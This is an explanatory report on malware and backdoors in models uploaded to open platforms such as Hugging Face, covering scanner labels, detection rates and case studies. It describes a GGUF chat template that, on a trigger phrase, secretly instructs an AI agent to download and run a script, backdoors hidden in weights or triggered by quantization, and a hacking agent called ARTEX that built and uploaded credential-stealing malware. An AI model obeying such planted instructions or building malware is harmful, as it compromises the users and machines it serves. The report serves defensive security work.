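# Unvetted uploads on open model platforms: what can be checked, and what platforms could do

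## How open model platforms work and what "safe" can mean

An open model platform, or hub, is a website where users publish AI models for others to download. Hugging Face, a New York company founded in 2016, runs the best-known one. Others include ModelScope in China and Google's Kaggle Models. Most models on these sites are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. A user who has the weights can run the model on their own machine, train it further or build it into a product.

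Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. In January, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) put the number of models at around 2.1 million in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*. If the two counts are comparable, the platform has gained about 3,500 models a day this year. More than 18 million people use the site, according to NVIDIA, which agreed in September to buy the company. Hugging Face had about 250 employees in 2025. Siddiq and colleagues call manual review at this scale impractical. Software scans the uploads instead, and most models get no other check before people start downloading them.

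### From the publisher's account to the user's machine

To upload a model to Hugging Face, a publisher logs in to an account, creates a new model, names it, makes it public or private and picks a licence. Hugging Face's guide, *Getting Started with Repositories*, says beginners can leave the licence blank for now. These steps create a repository, which holds the model's page and files and a history of every change. The publisher then adds files through the browser or with a typed command and saves them as a commit, a bundle of changes identified by a code called a hash. If the repository is public, the model is now public too. The guide treats the upload as complete at this point, and none of the steps so far involves a second person looking at the model.

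Besides the weights, a repository usually holds a model card, the publisher's own description of the model. Hugging Face strongly recommends a card but does not require one. Its *Model(s) Release Checklist* asks for the intended uses, training details, test results and known limitations, and for the name of the base model if this one is a modified version of another. Many cards are careful and complete, but all of this information comes from the publisher, who has the most interest in the model looking good.

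Every commit then triggers a scan, which is an automatic check of files for known signs of danger. This differs from an audit, in which someone examines a model and takes responsibility for the result. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a scan can take a few minutes. A file with no badge beside it may still be waiting to be scanned, or the scan may have failed. When a scanner judges a file unsafe, the platform shows visitors a warning and advises the owner to remove the file. Because the platform publishes files before scanning them, someone can download and run a malicious model before any scanner has checked it, as Siddiq and colleagues point out.

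To download a model, a user types the repository's name into a program or a line of code, and the software fetches the files. It fetches the current version unless the user specifies a commit by its hash, an option that Hugging Face's *Sharing* explains. Two colleagues who download from the same repository a week apart can therefore get different files.

Loading is the first step at which a model can do something to the user's machine, which until then has only copied data. The loading software reads the file, rebuilds the model's structure, restores the weights and returns a model ready for use (Ali and Case, 2026, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*). Some file types can run code during that process. Separately, some models have a design that standard software cannot rebuild, so their publishers include Python code with the weights. To let that code run, the user has to turn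 on a setting called `trust_remote_code` or something similar. Siddiq and colleagues found about 45,000 repositories with such code across five platforms. Such repositories make up only 2 to 4% of the models on the larger sites, but their code runs with the same rights as any other program the user starts. Siddiq and colleagues also read some 600 developer discussions, in which developers repeatedly made the mistake of thinking that the setting only lets the software read a model's descriptive data.

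### Variants and file formats

Many uploads are modified versions of someone else's model. A fine-tune is a base model that someone has trained further, for example on computer code or medical questions. This training changes the model's weights, so the publisher of a fine-tune could have changed anything about how the model responds.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a base model without replacing it. It is quick to download but does not work alone, so the user loads it together with the base model, which often comes from a different publisher.

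A quantized copy is a version of a model stored with less precise numbers so that it runs on machines with less memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Anyone can make a quantized copy of an open-weight model, and the person who does often has no connection with the original model's maker. Because quantizing changes the numbers, a user can't check the copy just by seeing whether it matches the original.

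Pickle is the oldest of three file formats that come up repeatedly, and the default for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A pickle file is closer to a program than to a document. It is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild a saved object, and those instructions can include fetching a function and running it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* lists "Don't use pickle" as its first remedy but acknowledges that the format "isn't going anywhere soon".

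Safetensors, a file format Hugging Face introduced in 2022, stores a short header followed by the weights as plain numbers, with no place for executable code. The same repository can also contain Python code, however, and a user who allows that code to run loses the protection the weight file offered.

GGUF is the usual format for quantized copies that people run on their own computers. It too holds data, consisting of a header, a table of descriptive entries, a table of contents and then the weights. One of the descriptive entries is normally the chat template, the text rules that turn a conversation into the input the model receives. Models in the other formats also have a chat template, usually in a separate file. Düzgün notes that programs that run GGUF models, such as llama.cpp, read only the parts of the file that the header points to.

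### Which platforms scan uploads

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared the official documentation of five platforms: Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub. Only Hugging Face documented any scanning of user uploads. Kaggle relied mainly on the isolation of its online notebooks, which presumably protects people who run a model there but not those who download it. PyTorch Hub is mainly a way to fetch models from the code-sharing site GitHub, and it runs whatever loading code it finds there.

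The finding still seems to hold. In January 2026, Siddiq and colleagues looked at a partly different set of five platforms (Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub), and again only Hugging Face had documented automatic scanning. On one platform, OpenMMLab, which had 16 repositories, people review every contribution before it goes up. Kaggle was not in their comparison, so the finding on Kaggle dates from 2025. Both teams relied on documentation, so a platform may scan uploads without having published that it does.

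The comparison of the original five platforms comes down to two general hosts, Kaggle and Hugging Face. Kaggle has absorbed TensorFlow Hub, PyTorch Hub points to GitHub, and *Uploading Models with KerasHub* (Saadat and Watson, 2024) sends Keras users to Kaggle or Hugging Face to publish their work. *Publish your Keras models on Kaggle and Hugging Face* (Görner, 2024) announced that Kaggle had opened to contributions from ordinary users, which happened only in May 2024.

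Hugging Face checks uploads more than its competitors do, and it would be odd to fault it for scanning. But it labels a model "Safe" when its scanners find nothing, so people who download from it are the most likely to mistake a scan for a review.

### Four claims in one word

The word "safe" was a problem before that label existed. Keras, a library for building models, has a loading option called `safe_mode`, on by default. Digregorio and colleagues found several ways for a model file to run code despite it. When they reported one of them, Google's security team answered, "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection." The Keras developers did fix the flaw. But the researchers' survey suggests that the name still matters, because practitioners tended to trust a setting on the basis of security claims in its name and documentation.

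"Safe", said of a downloaded model, can mean at least four things:

1. Loading: opening the file runs no hostile code.
2. Origin: the model comes from the publisher named on the page, and nobody has altered it on the way.
3. Behaviour: the model behaves as its card describes, with nothing hidden.
4. Purpose: nobody built it for harmful or unlawful use.

A model can be safe to load and still behave unsafely. Düzgün found malicious models on Hugging Face, including GGUF files from an account called timdedid. Opening one ran no hostile code, but its chat template checked the user's message for a certain phrase and, when the phrase appeared, added an instruction, invisible in the chat window, for an AI agent to download and run a script. This is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a particular input (the trigger) switches on. Here the backdoor was in the template, where a person who knows to look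 can read it, but a backdoor can also be in the weights, where there is no text to read. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors in the weights survived both further training and compression of the model.

A model can be unsafe to load even when its origin is confirmed. Ali and Case found a model on Hugging Face that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can type commands on the victim's machine. It had been online for three days without detection and had 108 downloads. If the publisher had signed the upload, the signature would have been valid. Signing attaches a cryptographic mark showing that a file comes from the holder of a key and has not changed since it was signed. Hugging Face states that this guarantees where a file came from, not that it is harmless. The site's verified badges likewise confirm only an organisation's identity.

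A model's stated origin can be false even when nothing else is wrong with it. For example, someone could re-upload an exact safetensors copy of a well-known model under an account name that resembles the maker's. The copy would load without problems and answer just as the original does, but the user may have trusted it only because of the account name.

Purpose differs from the other criteria because a model can have a harmful purpose without any technical fault. Suppose a developer trains a model to write fraudulent emails, publishes it under their own account as a safetensors file, and describes it accurately on the card. The file is safe to load, its origin is genuine, the model behaves as described, and a malware scanner would find nothing. Conversely, Siddiq and colleagues note that well-meaning contributors publish insecure loading code because they don't know any better.

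Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others, and sometimes no evidence at all. Examining a file can establish a lot about whether it is safe to load, but almost nothing about who made the model. A signature is evidence only of origin. Assessing behaviour requires running the model or studying its weights, and assessing purpose is a matter of judgement and law.

### A firm with a model to choose

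A hypothetical firm with twelve employees writes scheduling software for dental practices. Its contracts forbid sending client code to outside services, so it wants an AI coding assistant that runs in its own office. One of its developers finds a quantized GGUF copy of a fine-tuned coding model on Hugging Face, and it fits on the workstation the firm already owns. Nobody at the firm has heard of the account that published the copy. The page shows 4,000 downloads and a "Safe" label.

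This file is at least two steps removed from the base model, and possibly three parties worked on it: the company that trained the base model, whoever fine-tuned it for code, and the unknown account that made the smaller copy. The firm knows about the first two only because the third named them on the model card. The download figure is less reassuring than it looks, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, as Düzgün points out, and the five malicious models in that investigation had 2,428 downloads between them. The stakes are also fairly high, because the developer wants to connect the model to an agent that can edit files and run commands on a machine holding client code.

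Before deciding, the firm can check what the label covers, trace who published the model and what it was made from, inspect the files, lock the exact version it will run, test how the model behaves, and look for someone who can examine the weights. Reading the label takes a minute, but examining the weights takes a specialist, and a firm of twelve is unlikely to have one.

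## How often harmful uploads are found, and by whom

Before spending time on these checks, the firm might want to know how likely a model picked from Hugging Face is to be harmful. Three large searches of the site found very different rates, from about 22 models in a million to nearly 4 in a hundred, mostly because they counted different things.

### Three counts of one site

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes MalHug, a scanner for code that attacks a user's machine. MalHug ran for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It extracted the code from each model file without running it and picked out functions that an attacker could use. It then traced what the code did with data, such as collecting details of the user's system and sending them to an outside server. It also compared the code with known patterns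 of attack. Researchers reviewed the results by hand and classed 91 of 705,991 models as malicious, or about 129 per million.

Some of the 91 were proofs of concept, in which a researcher or hobbyist shows that an attack would work without doing any direct harm. In a similar search in early 2024, the security firm JFrog found roughly 100 models that took hidden actions when loaded, but it considered only 10 of them truly malicious, according to an Ars Technica story that l33tdawg (2024) reposted as *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*. If the same share of MalHug's finds were truly malicious, the rate of real attacks was about 13 per million. However, 133,058 of the repositories that MalHug covered were empty apart from a description. Excluding them raises the rate for all 91 to 159 per million.

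Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) gives a much larger figure. The security company's scanner, Guardian, has checked models on Hugging Face since October 2024. By 1 April 2025 it had covered 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, or 3.7% of repositories if each model is one repository. Guardian treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the publisher intended, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. This is reasonable for a warning system, but it means that an unknown and probably large share of the 51,700 models are harmless. Protect AI did not say how many it had confirmed as attacks.

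The most recent count comes from Düzgün's November 2026 scan, part of a project called Malspark. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scan included 3.27 million repositories, of which 226,310 had GGUF files. Düzgün looked for tampered chat templates and foreign data inside model files, and found five malicious models, all of them GGUF, or 22 per million GGUF repositories.

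| Count | Period | What counted as a find | Finds | Searched | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | To July 2024 | Hostile code, including proofs of concept | 91 | 705,991 models | 129 |
| Protect AI | To April 2025 | Any unsafe or suspicious issue | 51,700 | 1.41 million repositories | about 37,000 |
| Düzgün | 26 November 2026 | Tampered template or foreign data | 5 | 226,310 GGUF repositories | 22 |

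### Why the rates differ so much

The number of harmful uploads found depends heavily on the definition, as MalHug's intermediate results show. Its first filter found 3,960 uses of risky functions in model files. Of these, 3,775 involved `getattr`, which Hugging Face labels unsafe but Python programmers use routinely. Zhao and colleagues checked how the code used it and found no misuse. The same collection of models therefore yields either nearly 4,000 warnings or 91 malicious models, depending on how much the investigator checks before counting. Protect AI's total is closer to a count of warnings.

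The rate also depends on the denominator. Zhao and colleagues also found nine malicious scripts among 176,386 datasets, or 51 per million. But only 6,578 of those datasets included a script, and among them the rate is about 1,400 per million. Likewise, Düzgün's five models amount to 22 per million GGUF repositories but 1.5 per million of all the repositories scanned. The higher figure is the relevant one for someone choosing a GGUF file.

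Each search could also find only the kinds of attack its designers had thought of. Zhao and colleagues classed GGUF as a secure format because nobody knew how to make it run code, so MalHug would have skipped all five models that Düzgün found. A search for tampered templates and foreign data would miss an ordinary pickle file that attacks the user on loading. Protect AI added four new types of detection to Guardian in its first six months on the site, so its total could have grown even if uploads had stayed the same.

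Timing is harder to correct for. The malicious models and datasets in the MalHug study dated from March 2022 to June 2024, so at least one had apparently been available for about two years. The largest number dated from the first half of 2024, which Zhao and colleagues took as a sign of a growing threat. They may be right, but a survey of what is still online will tend to find recent uploads anyway, because people have had more time to report older ones and get them removed.

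All five of Düzgün's models were less than a week old. Hugging Face was gaining about 3,500 models a day, or about 21,000 over the six days in question, so five models is about 240 per million. That rate means little, because it comes from a single week and two malicious accounts, one of which posted three identical copies. Still, new uploads are plausibly riskier than the average model on the site, because nobody has had time to look at them.

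Excluding Protect AI's figure, which mixes attacks with warnings, the counts suggest that well under one model in a thousand contains a recognisable attack. At MalHug's rate, 3.27 million repositories would still include about 420 malicious ones.

### Two models that nobody had flagged

In January 2025, Hugging Face hosted a model called ballr7 and another whose name was a long string of zeros. Both contained code that opened a reverse shell to a fixed internet address. Neither imitated a well-known model, and the platform had not marked either as unsafe.

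ReversingLabs, a software security company, noticed the models because its own scanner picked up code that could start new processes and connect to a network. It reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and improved its scanner. It is unclear how long the models had been online before that.

The two models probably did little damage. ReversingLabs thought they looked like tests of a new method, and a user who tried to load one with PyTorch's standard loading function would only have got an error.

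### An account apparently run by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, a new account published a program for stealing passwords and access keys under the name llama-3.2-1b-tuned. The name suggests one of the many fine-tunes of Meta's small Llama models. JFrog found the upload, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had built, uploaded and tested the model. ARTEX is designed for hacking and in this case ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The evidence came from a mistake the agent made fourteen seconds after the upload, when it ran the program on its own machine and so sent its access key and database password to Hugging Face. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

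The account then uploaded nine test repositories. Five hours after the first model, it published a second, mistral-7b-utterance, under a new username that looked like a person's name. This upload had no weights, yet Hugging Face showed no warning on it. A visitor would have seen a familiar model family and an ordinary-looking publisher.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had stolen anything from a real victim. Two of the repositories were fake models, nine were tests, and two were there to receive stolen data. Someone counting malicious repositories could therefore count this episode as 13 cases or as two. Düzgün's scan two days later could not have found any of them, because the repositories were already gone.

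### Models that changed after upload

The Malspark models most resemble the one the dental software firm is considering. All five were GGUF files from little-known accounts, which advertised them as "uncensored", meaning that they do not refuse requests. On 21 and 22 November, the timdedid account, whose hidden instruction to AI agents is described in the previous section, posted three identical copies of a small model aimed at people who work in security. The other account, Mir2k, created 14 repositories on 22 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that twelve were empty and had the names of models that people expected to come out soon. Mir2k uploaded models to the other two.

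The busiest of these pages showed 1,488 downloads by 27 November. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners flagged none of the files.

Both Mir2k files contained a program for controlling a Windows computer remotely, but at first nothing in them prompted users to run it. On 26 November the account rewrote both chat templates twice in about nine hours, and from then on the models' output encouraged users to run the program. Anyone who read the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with them.

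Düzgün published the findings on 27 November, while all five models were still online. By the next day, Hugging Face had disabled them for breaking its content policy, so they had been up for four to seven days. A copy of one timdedid model was still available on Ollama, another service that distributes models that people run on their own computers, when Faisal wrote on 28 November.

### Who finds them

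Outsiders discovered the harmful models in all three cases. JFrog also found harmful models in 2024, none of which Hugging Face had detected, and Ali and Case found the reverse-shell model after it had been online for three days. In May 2026 another security company, HiddenLayer, reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that a malicious repository was posing as an OpenAI release.

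This record probably overstates the outsiders' share. A security company has good reason to publicise what it finds, because doing so advertises its products, while a platform has little reason to announce that it removed a bad upload. Hugging Face may catch many harmful models that never make the news. Still, the cases show that some working attacks get past its scanners and stay up until someone else notices them.

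Hugging Face acted quickly once someone noticed a harmful upload. It acted less than a day after ReversingLabs' report, on the day of upload in the JFrog case, and about a day after Düzgün's publication. Most of the exposure came before anyone noticed, and its length depended on when a researcher happened to look.

### What download counts say about victims

The title of Düzgün's Malspark report includes "2400+ Victims", but the figure is a count of downloads. One person can download a model several times, and many who download a model never run it. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k file before 26 November got the dormant program but not the template that would prompt them to start it. The timdedid models were dangerous mainly to people who had given an AI agent permission to run commands.

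Total downloads had risen to 2,807 by 28 November, according to Faisal. Some of the 379 extra downloads may have come from researchers who had read about the models and wanted to examine them.

Attackers can also inflate download counts to make a page look trustworthy. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the repository posing as an OpenAI release reached about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought the downloads were probably artificial.

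Faisal treats the download count as an upper limit on the number of people affected, but the true number could be higher. A company may download a model once and install it on fifty machines, and Hugging Face's counter does not include copies on other sites such as Ollama. The count is a rough measure of how much attention a model got. Finding out how many people it harmed would require finding infected machines. In the JFrog case, researchers could check whether stolen data had arrived, and they found no such data.

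### What the counts leave out

All three counts cover only Hugging Face. Zhao and colleagues listed 14 other model platforms in July 2024, the largest with about 41,000 models, but searched none of them. They also had to leave out about 55,000 Hugging Face models because access was restricted.

Counts of harmful models miss other harmful material on Hugging Face. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes 3,501 Spaces (small web applications that users host on Hugging Face) that promoted fake video game cheats. At least one of the installers they offered contained a program that steals data from Windows computers. Earlier that year, the security company Bitdefender found attackers using Hugging Face repositories to distribute Android malware, according to TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware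 Campaign* (2026). These uploads could harm people who had no interest in AI models and had only followed a link.

The largest omission is backdoors in the weights. MalHug looked for hostile code. Guardian can detect some backdoors that an attacker builds into a model's structure, but these differ from behaviour learned in training. Düzgün's tool can rebuild a clean GGUF file with the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain.

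Such backdoors are possible in the kind of file the firm wants to use. *Mind the Gap*, by Egashira, Staab and colleagues, demonstrated an attack in which a model behaves normally at full precision but maliciously once someone quantizes it to GGUF. Nobody knows how many public models have such a backdoor. The low rates in the three counts are not evidence that few do, because none of the searches would have found one.

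## Reading a platform's scan labels

The "Safe" label on the firm's coding model summarises the results of several scanners. They check for different signs of danger, and some cannot read every type of file. Each file's page shows the individual scanner results, which are often more useful than the summary.

### From the first scan to the final label

After every commit, a general malware scan checks all the files in the repository using ClamAV, a free antivirus program. Hugging Face says that once the owner removes an infected file, the repository will "appear back as safe", so a page without a warning may have had one before.

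Hugging Face also scans pickle files for imports, which are functions that a file fetches from other software on the user's machine. The scanner extracts the list of imports without running the file, shows it beside the file, and highlights anything suspicious. A Python programmer can also check the list, knowing that imports from PyTorch are normal but that a model has little need for a function that runs system commands.

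Hugging Face sorts imports into safe and unsafe on a best-effort basis and does not audit the software they come from. It warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves users responsible for deciding whether a file is safe. Parts of this documentation are old. In July 2026, it still described safetensors as an experiment and mentioned only the two scans above. It also said that ClamAV does not cover pickle attacks, although Cisco, which develops ClamAV, had announced in 2025 that an updated version could detect them in common model formats.

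Three other companies supply results. Protect AI's Guardian scans the files of all public repositories, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on that company. JFrog's scanner, added in March 2025, goes further by analysing what any code it finds in a model file would do. It does this because code inside model weights "is not always malicious", as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog puts it. VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files with many companies' antivirus products, announced in October 2025 that its results would appear on the file pages too.

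Hugging Face then labels the file with the most severe verdict from any of the scanners. This rule catches more attacks than a single scanner would, but it also produces more false alarms. Suppose two scanners each miss 20% of harmful files and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 4% of harmful files (0.2 × 0.2) but wrongly flag almost 10% of harmless ones (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). If the scanners tend to miss the same harmful files, the second one adds less protection but still adds false alarms.

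The rule also limits how much a more accurate scanner can help. JFrog said when it joined that its analysis eliminated 96% of the false positives from scanners on the platform. Even if the company's own figure is right, a "No issue" from JFrog cannot cancel another scanner's "Unsafe". Visitors benefit only if they open the individual results and decide which scanner to believe.

### Missing and queued results

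Since a scan normally takes a few minutes, a badge that is still missing the next day probably means that the scan failed.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, measured how often this happens with pickle files. They looked at Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found 10,125 files that might be pickles. Of these, 1,266 had no valid scan result. Nearly half of those did not need pickle, but the other 685 did, which is 7% of the 9,544 confirmed pickle files. One of the 685 came from an IBM Granite repository with 2.6 million downloads a month, so popularity does not guarantee that a scan has worked.

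Qin and colleagues inspected the 685 files by hand and found nothing malicious. A missing result on a popular model is therefore more likely to be due to a technical failure than an attack, but the user still learns nothing about the file from it.

People who download models with a typed command may not see a label. In a thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Is there any way to get model scan results*, someone who downloads this way asked how to check for malicious files before downloading. Another user pointed to an option, off by default, that returns scan results along with the list of files.

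### A test with eleven files

In 2025, Digregorio and colleagues tested the scanners by uploading eleven model files to Hugging Face, with the company's permission. Four were harmless, and seven would run an unwanted command when loaded. Most of the harmful files relied on flaws the researchers had found in Keras and in Skops, a library for sharing models made with the machine-learning toolkit scikit-learn. The flaws had been public for several weeks, which gave the scanner companies some time to respond.

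ClamAV returned "No issue" for all eleven files. The pickle scanner classified all eleven as "not a pickle", which was wrong for one of them. The final labels therefore depended only on Protect AI and JFrog.

| Upload | Number of files | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmful | 1 | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Harmful | 1 | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
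| Harmful | 1 | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmful | 1 | Suspicious | Queued | None |
| Harmful | 2 | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Harmless | 2 | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless | 2 | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Four of the seven harmful files got the right label, but three of those four had an "Unsafe" verdict from only one scanner, which is a good reason to use more than one. Protect AI recognised one of the files because it had added a definition for that kind of attack after the researchers published the flaw. Users are less protected against new flaws that nobody has written a definition for yet.

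The two harmful files labelled "Safe" were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022, and its developers present it as a secure way to share models, so a user who followed the advice to avoid pickle could well have downloaded one of these files.

One harmful file never got a final label. JFrog's result stayed at "Queued", even after the researchers uploaded the file again. Protect AI had already flagged the file as suspicious, but a visitor could see that only by checking the individual results.

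The two harmless files labelled "Unsafe" contained a custom component that did nothing. JFrog wrongly reported malicious code in them. Protect AI flagged them as suspicious because components of that type can run code, but it returned "No issue" for a harmful file that used the same type of component.

The test shows that both kinds of wrong label can occur, and that a harmful file can get a "Safe" label without any scanner having examined it properly. Its results shouldn't be turned into error rates, because it used only eleven files, and the researchers chose them to probe for weaknesses.

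### What has changed since the test

The developers of Keras and Skops have fixed the flaws, so up-to-date software should resist these particular attacks. But many users run older versions. Digregorio and colleagues found that versions of Keras from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer ones.

Hugging Face added VirusTotal's results in October 2025. VirusTotal said it was adding support for specialised tools that inspect model files, including the pickle scanner that Hugging Face already used. This could improve coverage of pickle files, but a second copy of the same scanner would tend to make the same mistakes.

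The ClamAV update may have come before the test. Cisco's announcement put the number of models on Hugging Face at nearly 1.9 million, while Digregorio and colleagues put it at over 2.1 million, which suggests that the update came first. If so, the new version was probably already running when ClamAV returned "No issue" for the harmful pickle file.

It is unclear whether the two Skops files would get a different label today. In October 2026, JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* listed nine model types, including pickle, PyTorch and GGUF but not Skops or the newer Keras format. The list describes JFrog's commercial product, and the version on Hugging Face may differ, but nothing in the list suggests that the gap in coverage has closed.

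### "Nothing found" and "not examined"

A clean result is evidence of safety only if the scanner would probably have flagged a harmful file. Suppose one in a thousand files in some format is harmful, and a scanner catches 90% of the harmful ones. A clean result then lowers the chance that a file is harmful to about one in ten thousand. If the scanner can't read the format, the chance stays at one in a thousand, whatever label the platform shows.

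The wording of the results makes these two situations hard to tell apart. In the test, Protect AI returned "No issue" both for harmless files in a format it could examine and for harmful files in a format it couldn't. JFrog's "not a model" result was at least a clue that something was wrong, because the files were models. Hugging Face's final label left out that clue and showed "Safe" in both cases.

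"Not a pickle" is the correct result for a safetensors or GGUF file, and it means that the dangers of pickle do not apply. It does not show whether the file is safe in other ways. For a format the user doesn't recognize, the same result may only mean that there was no pickle for the scanner to check.

A careful user can therefore start with the file's format, which its extension usually indicates, and then look for a scanner that supports that format. If no scanner does, the user should treat "Safe" as "unknown". The user should also check that the results cover the whole repository, not just the weights. ThreatRoundup reported that the ARTEX agent's second upload, whose danger lay outside the weights, drew no warning.

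Even a thorough scan of a supported format checks only whether opening the file runs hostile code, which is the first of the four meanings of "safe".

### Why harmless files get warnings

Of the 10,125 files that Qin and colleagues collected, 8,859 had a valid result from Hugging Face's pickle scan. The scan labelled 5,840 of these "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand, and every one was harmless.

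Most of the 21 were versions of YOLO, a popular family of models for recognising objects in images. Rebuilding these models involves `getattr`, a routine Python function that also accounted for most of the early warnings in the MalHug study. A YOLO file uses `getattr` to fetch one of the model's own functions, but an attacker could use it to fetch something dangerous, and a scanner that checks only for the name `getattr` can't distinguish these uses.

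This doesn't mean every "unsafe" label is a false alarm. The sample included only popular repositories, and attacks are probably more common in obscure ones. Hugging Face may also have removed some malicious files before the researchers could collect them. The researchers didn't check the "safe" and "caution" files by hand, so the study doesn't show how many attacks the scanner missed.

Qin and colleagues also compared scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle files. PickleScan is the tool Hugging Face uses, ModelScan comes from Protect AI, and Fickling is another free scanner. DITTO, which the researchers built, traces what a file would do with each import and then has a language model judge whether this looks like ordinary loading. The error rates below count only the files that each scanner could examine.

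| Scanner | Files examined | False positive rate | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless files that a scanner wrongly flags. PickleScan's rate is probably higher here than on an ordinary selection of models, because Hugging Face had either failed to scan or wrongly flagged as unsafe most of the harmless files. ModelScan has few false alarms, but it failed to examine a fifth of the files and missed some of the attacks in the rest.

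DITTO's results suggest that a scanner can avoid most false alarms without missing more attacks, but they depend on the language model it uses. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and made no mistakes with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It also takes about four seconds per file, compared with about a fifth of a second for the other scanners, though that seems acceptable for a file that thousands of people will open.

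False alarms are a nuisance for publishers too. In another forum thread, *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, someone who was "pretty sure" that a warning was wrong asked how to contest it. The flagged model, from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, rates the severity of software flaws. The person who replied said they didn't know the procedure, but quoted Hugging Face's disclaimer and the email address in it.

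A warning often means that a file could run code, even though the scanner may have no evidence that it does anything harmful. JFrog says that some models marked "Dangerous" on Hugging Face are harmless and that some malicious models don't have the mark. The best response to a warning is to leave the file unopened and read the individual reports. If they name only a routine function, the publisher may be honest. Even then, it is usually easier to find the same model in safetensors format than to prove that a pickle file is harmless.

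### How much a reassuring name matters

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with machine learning, recruiting them through social media and direct contact. The results cover only the 53 of 62 participants who had experience loading or sharing models. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about security.

Participants saw two pieces of Keras code for loading a shared model, identical except that one had `safe_mode` on and the other had it off. Mean comfort with running the code was 4.5 out of 10 with the setting off and 7.8 with it on. The number who worried that the model might run unwanted code fell from 44 with it off to 8 with it on, and half of those 8 were security specialists.

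Some increase is reasonable, because the setting blocks some attacks. But the researchers had found several ways around it, and a comparison with PyTorch suggests that the name played a part. PyTorch's protective setting has a plainer name, `weights_only`, and switching it on raised mean comfort only from 5.9 to 7.0. That increase may also have been smaller because the PyTorch setting requires users to get the code for the model's structure separately, which could have worried some of them.

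The survey offers less evidence about platform labels, since `safe_mode` is a setting in a program. But one question asked whether respondents' comfort would change when loading models from a site such as Hugging Face that has security scanners, and 39 of the 53 (73.6%) said it would increase. Mentioning the scanners in the question may have encouraged that answer, and people who feel more comfortable don't necessarily skip other checks.

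The sample is also small and self-selected, and Digregorio and colleagues call the results indicative rather than representative. Based on their statistical tests, the differences within the group are unlikely to be due to chance, but other developers might answer differently. Still, the direction of the results is believable. If most people relax when they hear that a platform scans its files, a "Safe" label on a file that no scanner could read may do more harm than no label.

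### Flagged models in public code

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) examined whether people avoid models with scan warnings. They took the 16,977 Hugging Face models listed in Protect AI's public database of security problems in January 2026 and searched GitHub for code containing the models' exact names.

Of the flagged models, 3,757 (22.1%) were mentioned in at least one project, with 21,313 mentions across 5,040 repositories. Flagged models also appeared in 1,239 Hugging Face Spaces, and 136 were the base for 419 fine-tunes.

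The most mentioned model, with 976 mentions, was one that Hugging Face made for testing software. The second, with 594 mentions in 449 repositories, classifies the sentiment of a text. It had more than 655,000 downloads, and Protect AI had flagged it because its pickle file could run code when opened. Only four of its 24 fine-tunes had moved to safetensors.

Nguyen and colleagues then studied how developers use flagged models in 1,156 Python files from 817 projects. They left out test files and used software to find recurring patterns in the code. Developers usually passed the model's name straight to a loading function or stored it in a variable first. Some code checked a condition before loading, for instance to decide which model to use or to see whether a copy was already on the machine. None of the recurring patterns included a check of where the model came from or whether the file had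 changed.

The researchers also found 533 places where code would load a flagged file and expose the user to the problem in the warning. In 261 of these, the developer had omitted or turned off an available protection. In the other 272, the loading function offered none.

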